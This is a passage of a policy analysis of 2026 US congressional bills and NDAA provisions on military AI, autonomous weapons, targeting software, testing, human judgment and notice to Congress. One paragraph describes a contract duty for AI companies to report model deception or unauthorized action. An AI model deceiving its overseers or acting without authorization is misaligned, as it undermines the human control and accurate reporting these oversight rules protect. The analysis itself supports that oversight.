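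The bill sets no penalty for breaking a ban and requires no regular compliance reports. Congress would learn of waivers but would have to use hearings, funding or investigations to find out about violations.

### Legal review and testing before fielding

A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, relies more on checks before a weapon enters service. Much of the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would turn Directive 3000.09 into law, including the directive's two senior reviews and most of its exemptions. The Senate sent the bill, S.4697, to the Armed Services Committee on June 8.

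The two main checks on a weapon are legal review and testing. Legal review covers whether the military could lawfully use the weapon in the ways it expects to. It does not cover each later strike, so a weapon that passes can still hit the wrong building because someone gave it bad coordinates. Testing measures whether the weapon works reliably in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to jam or deceive it.

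Schiff's bill is stricter than the directive in several places. The directive calls for a preliminary legal review before development, while the bill would require a complete one. Just Security considers the bill's testing rules the most thorough of the Senate proposals, because the tests must include a realistic civilian presence and must be done however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through faster purchasing processes.

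Schiff's bill would also narrow the directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons. If the area such a weapon defends includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure, a senior review would have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and their property. The requirement would cover a defensive system around a base inside a city, for example, but not one on a ship in the open ocean.

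Another provision would require drones and other unmanned weapons to be designed so that, if they lose contact with their operators, they do not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. This would prevent one of the more tempting uses of autonomy, letting a drone keep searching for new targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link. The drone could still finish an attack on a target that its operator had selected before losing contact.

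The bill would make a commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", however much AI contributed. It defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that might have been Admiral Cooper for many of the strikes on Iran. The commander must also exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". No admiral could personally weigh a thousand targets in a day, so the Pentagon would have to slow its strikes or treat general orders covering a whole class of them as enough, which the wording seems to allow.

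The RAIDA Act, from Democratic Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, also focuses on testing. Reed is the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee. According to Just Security, the bill would require testing throughout a system's life and would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need to keep the risk to life acceptable. But its testing rule doesn't specify what a system must achieve to pass or who should run the tests.

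The bill also has an unusual provision that would let the defense secretary exempt a weapon from the legal and review requirements by finding that it is "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and operates under continuous human supervision. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress of the intended use, and the exemption would apply only if Congress did not object.

There is a reasonable case for this. If a supervised weapon makes fewer mistakes than the one it would replace, a long review could keep troops using the more dangerous weapon. But the secretary's finding would exempt the weapon from reviews that might show the finding to be wrong.

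An objection might also have little force. Under *INS v. Chadha*, it would bind the secretary only if Congress passed it as a law. If Congress did not act, the weapon could go ahead.

### Senior approval and notice to Congress

Senator Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), covers more of the targeting cycle. It would have the Pentagon designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence" and require senior approval before they go into operation. The Pentagon would have to designate AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that combines intelligence or recommends targets, both of which Maven does.

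The approving official would have to be at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and would have to give the decision in writing. Before approving a use, the official would confirm that the Pentagon had:

- tested the system under realistic conditions and completed a legal and policy review;
- written down the intended missions, the known limitations and the ways in which the system can fail;
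- trained its users and given them procedures for overriding it or shutting it off;
- arranged for logs, continuous monitoring and a fallback if the system breaks down.

The official would have to apply these requirements only "as appropriate to the application", which leaves room to do less for a system the Pentagon wants quickly. But a named person would have signed the approval, so if a targeting tool later failed, the committees would know whom to question and could compare the approval with what happened.

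The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the system, its mission, its tests and safeguards, and the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead give notice up to 48 hours after deployment and explain the delay. The committees could raise concerns but would have no power to stop the deployment.

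If a new category of targeting AI had gone into use when the Iran campaign began on February 28, advance notice would have been due by February 13. Under the exception, notice would have been due by March 2, after the US had struck more than 1,000 targets.

The bill might not have required any notice. It requires notice of the *initial* deployment of a *category*, and the military had been using Maven for years. The Pentagon could argue that adding Grok to an existing targeting system did not create a new category. The committees might then first learn of the addition at the annual briefing. Gillibrand could close this gap by requiring notice when the Pentagon makes a major change to the model or its mission.

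Another part of the bill would require the Pentagon to add reporting duties to its contracts with AI companies, including existing contracts. A company that supplies an advanced model would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a theft of the model, a foreign attempt to access it, or tampering with its data or supply chain. It would have seven days to report a previously undisclosed serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior, such as deception or unauthorized action. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell the armed services committees.

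These reports mostly cover the security and behavior of the model. If a model with no sign of tampering recommended a clinic as a target because its map was out of date, the company might have nothing to report and might never find out. The Pentagon's own records would be a better place to look for such an error.

Gillibrand's bill would also ban using AI to select nuclear targets, Arms Control Today reported. That goes beyond Slotkin's proposed ban on AI executing a launch.

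### Checks on targets, operators and skills

The House bill with the plainest rule for AI-assisted targeting is the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Representatives Don Beyer (D-Va.), Tom Barrett (R-Mich.) and Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) introduced it five days before the full House passed its NDAA. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment.

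This would stop a commander from acting on Maven's output alone. It could also slow a large campaign considerably, since somebody would have to verify every AI-generated target. Targets chosen before the war would be easier to check than a mobile launcher that appears for ten minutes. The requirement's effect would depend largely on what counts as a non-AI source, because AI now helps sort and interpret many of the images and messages analysts would use.

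Requiring a second source would not catch every error. In the 2019 Barisha raid, another camera would have confirmed the vehicle that Maven detected but would not have shown that its passengers were farm laborers. Reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error, and a second source would not help if it were equally out of date.

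The bill's more general rule is easier to satisfy. Any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", having a person watch a weapon that selects its own targets might be enough. Missile defense systems are exempt, presumably because they may have only seconds to react.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on his Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which is meant to make human responsibility workable through the design of weapons and the training of the people who use them. The bill would require commanders or operators to understand the situation in which a weapon is operating, and design and testing would have to support that understanding. It would not ban a weapon simply for being autonomous, but would count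 against one whose operators could not follow or control what it was doing.

Kelly's bill would also require a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the Pentagon's policy chief. This would give some legal protection to work that the Pentagon has been cutting, although Just Security notes that the provision isn't connected to the AI rules in the rest of the bill.

Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, also wrote the WARP Act. It would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or weakens people's performance, identify the jobs most affected, and look for ways to reduce the harm. The bill would not delay or prohibit any system, but the study could be useful because most of the other bills depend on people noticing when software is wrong, and the Pentagon needs to know whether they keep the skills to do that.

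### What the Senate committee adopted

When the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its NDAA in June, the Republican majority accepted the AI rules into the base text, the draft that members then amend. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," Slotkin said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Slotkin had a reason to stress the agreement, but the majority's acceptance supports her point, because most of the proposals had come only from Democrats.

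Section 1647 is the main provision, and it mostly follows the Coons-Reed bill. It covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. The Pentagon would have to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, understand the situation it is operating in and make sure its use is lawful. Kelly had proposed similar requirements, and *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits him with adding a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

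The section would write the directive's review process into law. Before fielding a system, the Pentagon would have to review its design for human oversight and for the risk to people and things that are not targets, test it in realistic conditions and update its legal review. The Pentagon would also place each system in one of two risk tiers, each requiring a different level of human judgment. Much of the rule's effect would therefore depend on how many systems the Pentagon put in the stricter tier.

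The testing might be harder to carry out than the bill assumes. The director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that the systems work as expected against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the budget of the director's office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Unless the appropriations committees restored the money, the office could delay approvals or approve systems after fairly shallow tests.

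Section 1647 would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, so that units could learn from one another's problems. The Senate bill would require training in how to use these systems and how to question, override or disengage them. Under Section 1653, the defense secretary would issue regulations to keep every use of force under a clear human chain of command, and humans would remain responsible for the use of any weapon.

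The Senate bill keeps Slotkin's three bans and drops the waiver. Its nuclear ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is closer to Slotkin's stated aim than the wording in her own bill. But the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The bill's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

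Just Security considers the bans stronger without the waiver, and on paper they clearly are, since the secretary could no longer set the third ban aside. But that ban still depends on whether human judgment is "appropriate", which the Pentagon would usually decide. Officials who wanted an exception might just read the word more loosely. Under Slotkin's version, they would have had to certify test results and tell Congress within five days. Congress might therefore learn more from a narrow waiver with quick notice than from a ban with no exceptions, if the ban's key term stays vague.

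The committee supports military use of AI. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the draft also calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

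### What the House would require

The House bill leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Section 1089 would have the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, write doctrine for using unmanned autonomous systems. The section calls for compliance with legal and safety requirements but sets no specific safeguards, so the group could meet this requirement by restating existing law.

Jacobs wrote the two stronger provisions. Section 1502 would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the program would track and fix problems that arise in developing, testing, buying and operating AI across the department. It would not block a deployment, but it could help afterward if reports of one failure led the Pentagon to correct other systems before they failed too.

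Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and apply it to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. That would bring software like Maven under the policy. The update would have to cover human responsibility, testing, training, human intervention and the ability to trace what a system did. It would also sort systems into categories with different constraints. But the Pentagon would decide how strict those rules are.

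The president has already ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, and did not tell it to include any of this. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to address a list of subjects, even if it had finished the president's revision first. But section 1524 would be less secure than the Senate's section 1647, because the Pentagon could later weaken the details without asking Congress.

The House bill would also create a framework for getting new AI models onto Pentagon networks faster. This does not necessarily conflict with section 1502, since a common process could make models easier to track. But if the Pentagon set up the framework before the reporting program, new models could reach users before anyone had a reliable way to record their failures.

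### Arguments for and against the provisions

Supporters mainly want rules that a later official cannot remove. Slotkin argues that Congress is behind in setting limits and that the US can have such limits and still win the AI race against China. In its summary, Slotkin's office calls for the armed forces to adopt tested AI faster, while keeping some decisions under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". On this view, even a very accurate machine should not decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

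Outside groups have made similar arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, backed the Senate text in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* and criticized the House for failing to strengthen human oversight and control. In a statement on the House draft, ARI welcomed its steps toward an AI-literate workforce and faster deployment but wanted clear standards for testing advanced systems. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust limits in the final NDAA to protect safety and ethics and keep the Pentagon within the law.

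The first argument against the provisions is that they are unnecessary. Pentagon officials say that people already make the decisions about lethal force, and several of the bills borrow the department's language. If the directive works, turning it into law could add paperwork without changing how anyone uses a weapon. But programs don't necessarily follow department policy, as the GAO's October survey on the responsible AI tenets suggests.

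A better objection is that laws are hard to update. Emil Michael and Senator Rounds had both argued that policy on autonomous weapons needs frequent revision. Slotkin's reference to the 2023 directive is especially open to this objection because it would tie the rules for a fast-changing technology to a particular document. If that text blocked a useful safety feature, the Pentagon might need an act of Congress to change the rule. A requirement to test weapons in realistic conditions is less likely to go out of date, since the Pentagon can change the tests as the technology changes.

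*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House bill as favorable to innovation and the Senate's approach as sometimes more rigid. That comparison concerns Pentagon procurement in general, but the bills' AI sections differ in the same way. The House would give the department room to adjust its rules, while the Senate would require it to return to Congress for important changes.

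Reviews also take time, and a delay can lead to deaths if the new system would have protected troops or civilians better than the old one. This is the reasoning behind the Coons-Reed exemption and Slotkin's waiver. It is a good argument for a fast review with a clear standard of evidence, but a weaker one for skipping review, because the Pentagon needs some evidence to know that the new system is better.

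Other critics think the bills do too little. Just Security points out that none of the Senate proposals systematically requires an assessment of likely harm to civilians before the military deploys an AI system. Nor do they require a review of strikes in which AI may have contributed to civilian deaths. They also do not limit the pace of strikes, so a commander could comply with nearly every provision and still approve targets too quickly to examine them properly.

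The Senate's approach looks better suited to the problem Congress has identified, which is that the Pentagon can currently change its own limits. The House's wider directive would improve on the current one but would not solve that problem. The Senate's rules would still leave officials a lot of discretion over testing, risk tiers and the meaning of appropriate judgment.

### The votes and the negotiations

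The votes on the two NDAAs are a poor measure of support for the AI provisions, because the main disputes were about Iran and money. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44-12 on June 4, with the support of its top Democrat, Adam Smith of Washington. The Senate committee approved its version 18-9 later that month.

On July 14 a motion to begin debating the Senate's bill failed 50-46, short of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending. The Senate never voted on amendments, so senators outside the committee had no chance to change the AI sections on the floor.

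The House passed its bill 216-212 on July 22. Smith, who had backed much the same bill in committee seven weeks earlier, argued that supporting anything for defense meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the bill to the Senate. That gave Senate Democrats another reason to oppose the package.

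Staff from the two committees began negotiating a compromise in September even though the Senate had not passed its version. The four leaders of the armed services committees planned to meet for the first time in late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, does not list the AI safeguards among the major disputes as of November 17, which include total spending, Iran, shipbuilding, stock buybacks by defense companies and the Pentagon's name.

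That could be good news for the safeguards if it means the negotiators mostly agree on them. It could also mean the safeguards are a minor item that either side would trade for something it wants more. Even if both chambers agreed on them, they might not survive. Both bills would give the military more rights to repair its own equipment, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, cast doubt on whether major changes would make the final text. The two bills' AI sections differ much more than their repair sections.

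Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, lists a related provision, the Senate's proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems, among the unresolved differences. In early December, Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with its own version, while support for a command in the NDAA looked tenuous. Congress could adopt either the command or the AI safeguards without the other.

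Negotiators had not published a compromise by December 5. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told reporters in November that the NDAA and the defense spending bill would "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily reported. The stopgap law that funds the Pentagon expires on December 11, so a dispute over spending could hold up the AI rules too. Smith has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

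If Congress does not enact an NDAA by January 3, 2027, both versions and all seven separate bills lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control that day. Reed, whose bill is the main source of section 1647, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Smith the House Armed Services Committee. They could put the same language into a new bill and might strengthen it.

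Democrats and their allies had won at least 55 Senate seats by mid-November, short of 60, so they would still need some Republican support. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. The new Congress could take up a late fiscal 2027 NDAA or wait for the fiscal 2028 NDAA, which on the usual timetable would become law around December 2027, nearly two years after the raid in Venezuela.

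## Which systems and operations the rules would cover

A testing rule, however strict, applies only to systems that meet the law's definition of a covered system. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. Section 1647 of the Senate bill would cover autonomous weapons and some targeting software, while section 1524 of the House bill would cover almost any AI meant to inform a decision about using force. The House bill has the widest definition, but the Senate bill would set firmer requirements for the systems it covers.

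### How the three texts define a covered system

The Department of Defense directive sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", so it covers software only when that software is part of a weapon. Michael Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the directive excludes cyber capabilities because other policies already govern them.

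Section 1647 appears in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) as the Senate committee reported it in June. It covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports four tasks in a lethal attack:

- validating a target, which means confirming that it meets the legal criteria for attack, including who or what it is;
- deciding to engage, which means an authorized official's decision to use force against a validated target;
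- acquiring a target, which means locating, identifying and tracking one that the military has already designated;
- developing engagement parameters, which means calculating the timing, geometry and limits of an attack on a designated target.

Three of these tasks concern targets the military has already validated or designated. The section would therefore cover the later steps of the targeting cycle but leave out much of the work of finding possible targets and deciding which deserve attention.

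The section's coverage could shrink further because one of its exceptions exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the human-control requirements and the reviews. Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven is such a system. The better reading is that Maven stays covered, because the exceptions apply to categories of autonomous weapons and the lawyers' argument would leave the four targeting tasks with almost nothing to cover. But the Pentagon would be the first to interpret the law, and Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the exception.

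Another clause could weaken the ban on using AI to monitor people in the United States, which the committee took from Senator Slotkin's bill. The clause exempts every system except lethal autonomous weapons and the listed targeting tools from "the requirements of this section", which include the ban. A program that searches purchased location data for protesters does not support a lethal attack, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to it, though the committee presumably did not intend that.

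The House would define the AI covered by its rules according to the decisions it affects. Section 1524 would require new policy for AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions associated with using force. The May subcommittee draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendation as examples. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" because the Pentagon would need some kind of governance for the tools it used to plan strikes in Iran.

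But the House bill would require less for covered systems than the Senate bill would. Under the May draft, the Pentagon would have a year to write the policy and could keep using its current tools until then. It could also set different rules for targeting software than for weapons. Every six months through 2032, the defense committees would get a report on which systems and uses the Pentagon had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

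### Five systems tested against the definitions

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Senate section 1647 | House section 1524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Covered | Covered, with a possible loophole for target classes | Covered |
| Language model that ranks targets for human approval | Probably not covered | Covered if staff have already validated the targets | Covered |
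| Imagery tool whose detections an analyst checks | Probably not covered | Covered if it helps confirm a target or track a designated one | Covered if meant for target development |
| Software that estimates civilian presence | Not covered | Covered when staff use it to plan a particular attack | Covered if it materially influences the decision |
| Logistics planner | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |

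A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. If it selects the target itself, it is an autonomous weapon under the directive and normally needs the senior review. The Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radar emitters by the early 1990s, arguably fits that definition, according to Tan. The Altius drone from the US company Anduril is harder to classify. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The drone could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how a unit uses it.

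The directive treats a weapon sent against a particular formation of tanks as semi-autonomous. But Tan describes a case in which the formation scatters before a swarm of drones reaches it. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still selected the targets.

The Senate definition may be looser than the directive on this point. A weapon would not count as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track a target class" that an operator designated by the time of launch. A class could include every radar of a certain type, which is much wider than one formation. Terminal guidance normally means the last phase of flight, so the exclusion should not cover a munition that searches for an hour, but the bill does not define when that phase begins. The bill has a tighter exception elsewhere for guided weapons, which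 applies only if a person designated the individual target and the weapon does not choose among several. Negotiators could use that wording in the definition as well.

The directive probably does not cover a language model that ranks a target list, because the model is not a weapon. Section 1647 would cover the model if it ranked targets that staff had already validated, because the ranking would support the decision to engage. If the model ranked possible targets so that analysts knew which to examine first, the Pentagon could argue that it supported neither validation nor the decision to engage. Yet that ranking can affect which people and buildings the military investigates.

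Section 1524 would cover both kinds of ranking, but the word "intended" leaves some doubt about whether it would cover general-purpose tools. A chatbot on a Pentagon network may be meant for office work, but an officer could still paste a target list into it. To cover that case, the Pentagon would have to write a policy that covers uses as well as products. The May draft moves toward this by requiring reports on "use cases".

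Whether section 1647 would cover an imagery tool that marks vehicles would depend on when the analyst used it. The section would probably not apply to a search of a desert for unknown missile launchers, because no one would have designated a target yet. Following a launcher that a commander had already designated would count as target acquisition, and using the tool to confirm that a vehicle was a launcher would count as validation. The section's wording could miss a case like the 2019 Barisha raid, in which Maven detected the farm laborers' vehicle before people judged it hostile. Section 1524 would cover the tool if the Pentagon meant it for target development, even if an analyst checked every detection.

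Sections 1647 and 1524 could both cover software that estimates how many civilians are near a target, although it is not a weapon either. Section 1647 would cover it when staff used it to set the timing or angle of a particular attack, because the bill's definition of engagement parameters refers to limits on collateral effects. It would not cover a general map of where a city's residents had fled. Section 1524 would cover an estimate that materially influenced a decision to strike, and a low estimate could easily do that. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, lists assessments of expected civilian harm among the military uses of AI that most directly affect civilians.

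The Senate bill's risk tiers suit this software poorly. The bill sorts autonomous weapons by the danger to human life if they fail, and other AI by whether it uses protected personal data and whether its failure would severely affect its mission. A tool for counting civilians should fall in the stricter tier, because a wrong count defeats its purpose. But officials could define the mission of a target-ranking model as speeding up planning, and treat its errors about civilians as minor failures.

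A logistics planner that schedules fuel and spare parts falls outside the directive and section 1647, and should fall outside section 1524 too. The status of a planner that allocates munitions among bases is less clear, since staff can only choose weapons that are available. The May draft does not define "materially", so the Pentagon would have to decide how strong an influence must be to count.

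### Whether to cover the whole targeting cycle

The best reason to cover the early steps is that errors can enter long before a commander approves a strike. Suppose an imagery tool mislabels a bus as a missile carrier, a second program ranks the bus as a high priority, and a third proposes a weapon. The commander sees a target that several tools appear to support, but all of them relied on the same label. A rule that covered only the final recommendation would not require anyone to test the imagery tool.

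The commander may have no way to notice the error. Human Rights Watch argues that AI can produce unreliable inferences without any sign on the screen that they are unreliable, so people apply the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has some protection against this because it involves many planners with different expertise. AI may take the same factors into account, but it is almost impossible to see how it weighed them.

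Early uses of AI vary a lot in risk. Just Security considers an imagery tool fairly safe if an analyst later verifies its findings. It is more concerned about tools that nominate targets, recommend strikes or analyze "patterns of life" (inferring what people are doing from their routines). Human Rights Watch goes much further than either bill, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place.

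The main objection to a wide definition is that much military software, including AI weather forecasts and translation programs, supports decisions about force in some way. If each tool needed the Senate's reviews, the under secretary for research and engineering or another designated official would have to verify it before prototyping and again before fielding. A tool in the stricter tier would also have to meet 12 testing requirements. Reviewing many ordinary tools this way could leave less time for the most dangerous ones.

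Another drawback is delay, even for tools meant to protect civilians. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he also warned against constraining AI unnecessarily, and thought the hard part would be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improved.

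Applying the rules to ordinary software could raise its price. A company that sells the same translation program to hospitals and the Army might have to test and document a separate military version. A large contractor could absorb that cost, but a small supplier might stop selling to the Pentagon.

The House draft partly addresses these objections. It would have the Pentagon categorize systems by factors such as mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences, so a translation program could get a light check and a target-ranking model a demanding one. That seems better than leaving out most early targeting tools, as the Senate would. But section 1524 sets no minimum for the demanding category. Congress could fix this by applying the Senate's duties to any tool that identifies, ranks or recommends targets, and letting the Pentagon set lighter rules for the rest.

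### Redefining the weapon or updating the definitions

CSIS would bring targeting software under the directive by redefining autonomous weapons. Its definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding it. CSIS argues that software selects and engages, in the directive's sense, when it combines sensor data, picks a target and sends one of a thousand drones to attack it, even if the drone itself makes no choices.

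The proposal might not change much for Maven as the Pentagon describes it. CSIS keeps the directive's test of whether an operator has to intervene, so software that waits for a person's approval would stay outside the definition. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a much broader definition that could include a target-ranking model. The Pentagon would have to decide which version to adopt.

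CSIS wants the military to adopt autonomy faster and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous drones in Ukraine. It recommends that the US government own the software that coordinates its drones and that troops train with that software from the start. The wider definition fits this aim because it would put the software through testing and review before the military came to depend on it.

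Tan thinks the existing classes of weapon mostly work but need clearer boundaries. The Pentagon could explain how narrowly an operator must define a target group, and how the classes apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Keeping familiar terms has some value. International talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade, and Tan attributes their limited progress partly to disagreements over definitions.

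The two proposals overlap, since Tan also expects autonomy to spread from individual weapons to networks of connected systems. The Pentagon has already started building such a network. In June it announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, NDTV reported, and said that human judgment would stay at the center of every targeting decision. CSIS's definition would cover one of these agents if it began attacking targets without approval, and Tan's update could clarify its status. But neither proposal would clearly cover an agent that recommends a target and then waits for approval. To cover that agent, Congress would need something like the House's test of whether the software influences the decision.

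### Operations that fall between laws and committees

A covered system might still escape the Senate's rules during a war. Section 1647 is not to be interpreted as preventing "the rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. This clause is not an outright exemption, and the Pentagon could follow it by reviewing urgent systems faster. But officials could also cite it to justify using an unreviewed targeting tool in a campaign like the one in Iran.

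US strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific have killed more than 200 people, according to Just Security. It considers the strikes to be outside armed conflict and therefore subject to human rights law, but the Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. There is little public evidence about whether AI helped to choose the boats.

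Section 1647 could cover AI used in these strikes, because its definition does not require a war. However, while the bill requires compliance with international law in general, its reviews refer mainly to the law of war, which lets forces attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Human rights law generally allows officials to kill only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. A model could therefore identify drug smugglers correctly every time and still contribute to unlawful killings. Congress could require each legal review to specify which body of law governs the planned use.

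Intelligence agencies fall into another gap because Congress divides their oversight among several committees. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so the AI rules in sections 1647 and 1524 would not bind it. The intelligence committees oversee its covert operations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, is part of the Pentagon but also answers to the intelligence committees. President Trump's June memorandum set AI policy for both intelligence and warfare, but Congress writes rules for each in separate yearly bills.

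If the CIA used a model to locate a person and passed the location to the military, section 1647 would cover the military's tools for validating the target but not the CIA's model. The armed services committees might find that the military had tested its system properly, without learning that an untested model had supplied the location. Matching rules in the intelligence bill would close much of this gap.

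Allies can receive targeting software without any of these reviews. The Senate's human-control requirements apply to AI "to be utilized by the Department", which would not include software an ally bought for its own forces. The United States has standards for transferring conventional arms, but Just Security finds no similar framework for military AI. The government can already restrict exports, and in June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them from all users. But the government can keep a model from rivals this way without checking how an allied military would use it.

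Closer cooperation could make such transfers more common. Both bills support a US-Israel initiative for joint research, testing and industrial cooperation in defense technology, according to MeriTalk. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove it from the House bill, but Republicans and most Democrats voted no. Allies can also pass targets to the United States. In a joint campaign, a target that Israel found with its own AI could reach American planners as ordinary intelligence, and section 1647 would not cover the Israeli tool.

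### When a model changes after approval

Companies can replace the model inside an approved system within months. Under section 1647, each approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant", a term the bill does not define. According to public accounts, both Claude and Grok were part of Maven during the Iran campaign. If the Pentagon had approved Maven with one of them, it could argue that the other was similar enough because it did the same job. That assumption would be risky because different models can make different mistakes with the same target list.

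The bill would require tests after a change to check that critical safety features still worked, and the director of operational test and evaluation could order more if the system behaved in new ways. But those tests might not show that a new model was worse at recognizing a clinic. The bill also does not clearly require senior officials to approve an updated system again before the three years end. The current directive is stricter for autonomous weapons, which need a new review if changes take them outside their original approval.

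Software already in use might also avoid the first review. The Senate bill covers systems "under development or being fielded" and older ones that the Pentagon approved or exempted under Directive 3000.09. Maven does not clearly fit either group, because the military has used it for years and may never have put it through the directive's process. New features should still need review, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming systems already in use.

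The House draft puts more weight on speed. It calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" capabilities after major changes to their software, models or data, and for periodic reevaluation. Another section would create a registry of the versions, performance and security of AI on department-wide platforms. The registry would cover Maven only if the Pentagon counted it as a department-wide platform. The Senate would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing its plans to add or remove models, but only for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform.

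None of these rules bases the need for a new approval on how much the model's performance has changed. The Pentagon could test each new version on the same set of past cases, including some involving schools, clinics and other protected sites, and require a new approval if errors rose beyond a fixed limit. A minor update could then go into use quickly, while a model that had become worse at recognizing civilians would need another review.

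## Human judgment as a legal requirement

Testing will not catch every error, so nearly all of the 2026 proposals also rely on people to notice when an AI system is wrong. Few officials openly disagree. Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in May that military personnel must have the final say on AI-aided targeting decisions, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. Days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other groups cited the speech in a letter to the armed services committees, but went further, asking that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The Pentagon's directive does not require that, and the Senate bill might not either.

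### Three standards for human involvement

| Standard | Where it comes from | What it asks for | Must a person approve each strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive 3000.09 | Designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force | No |
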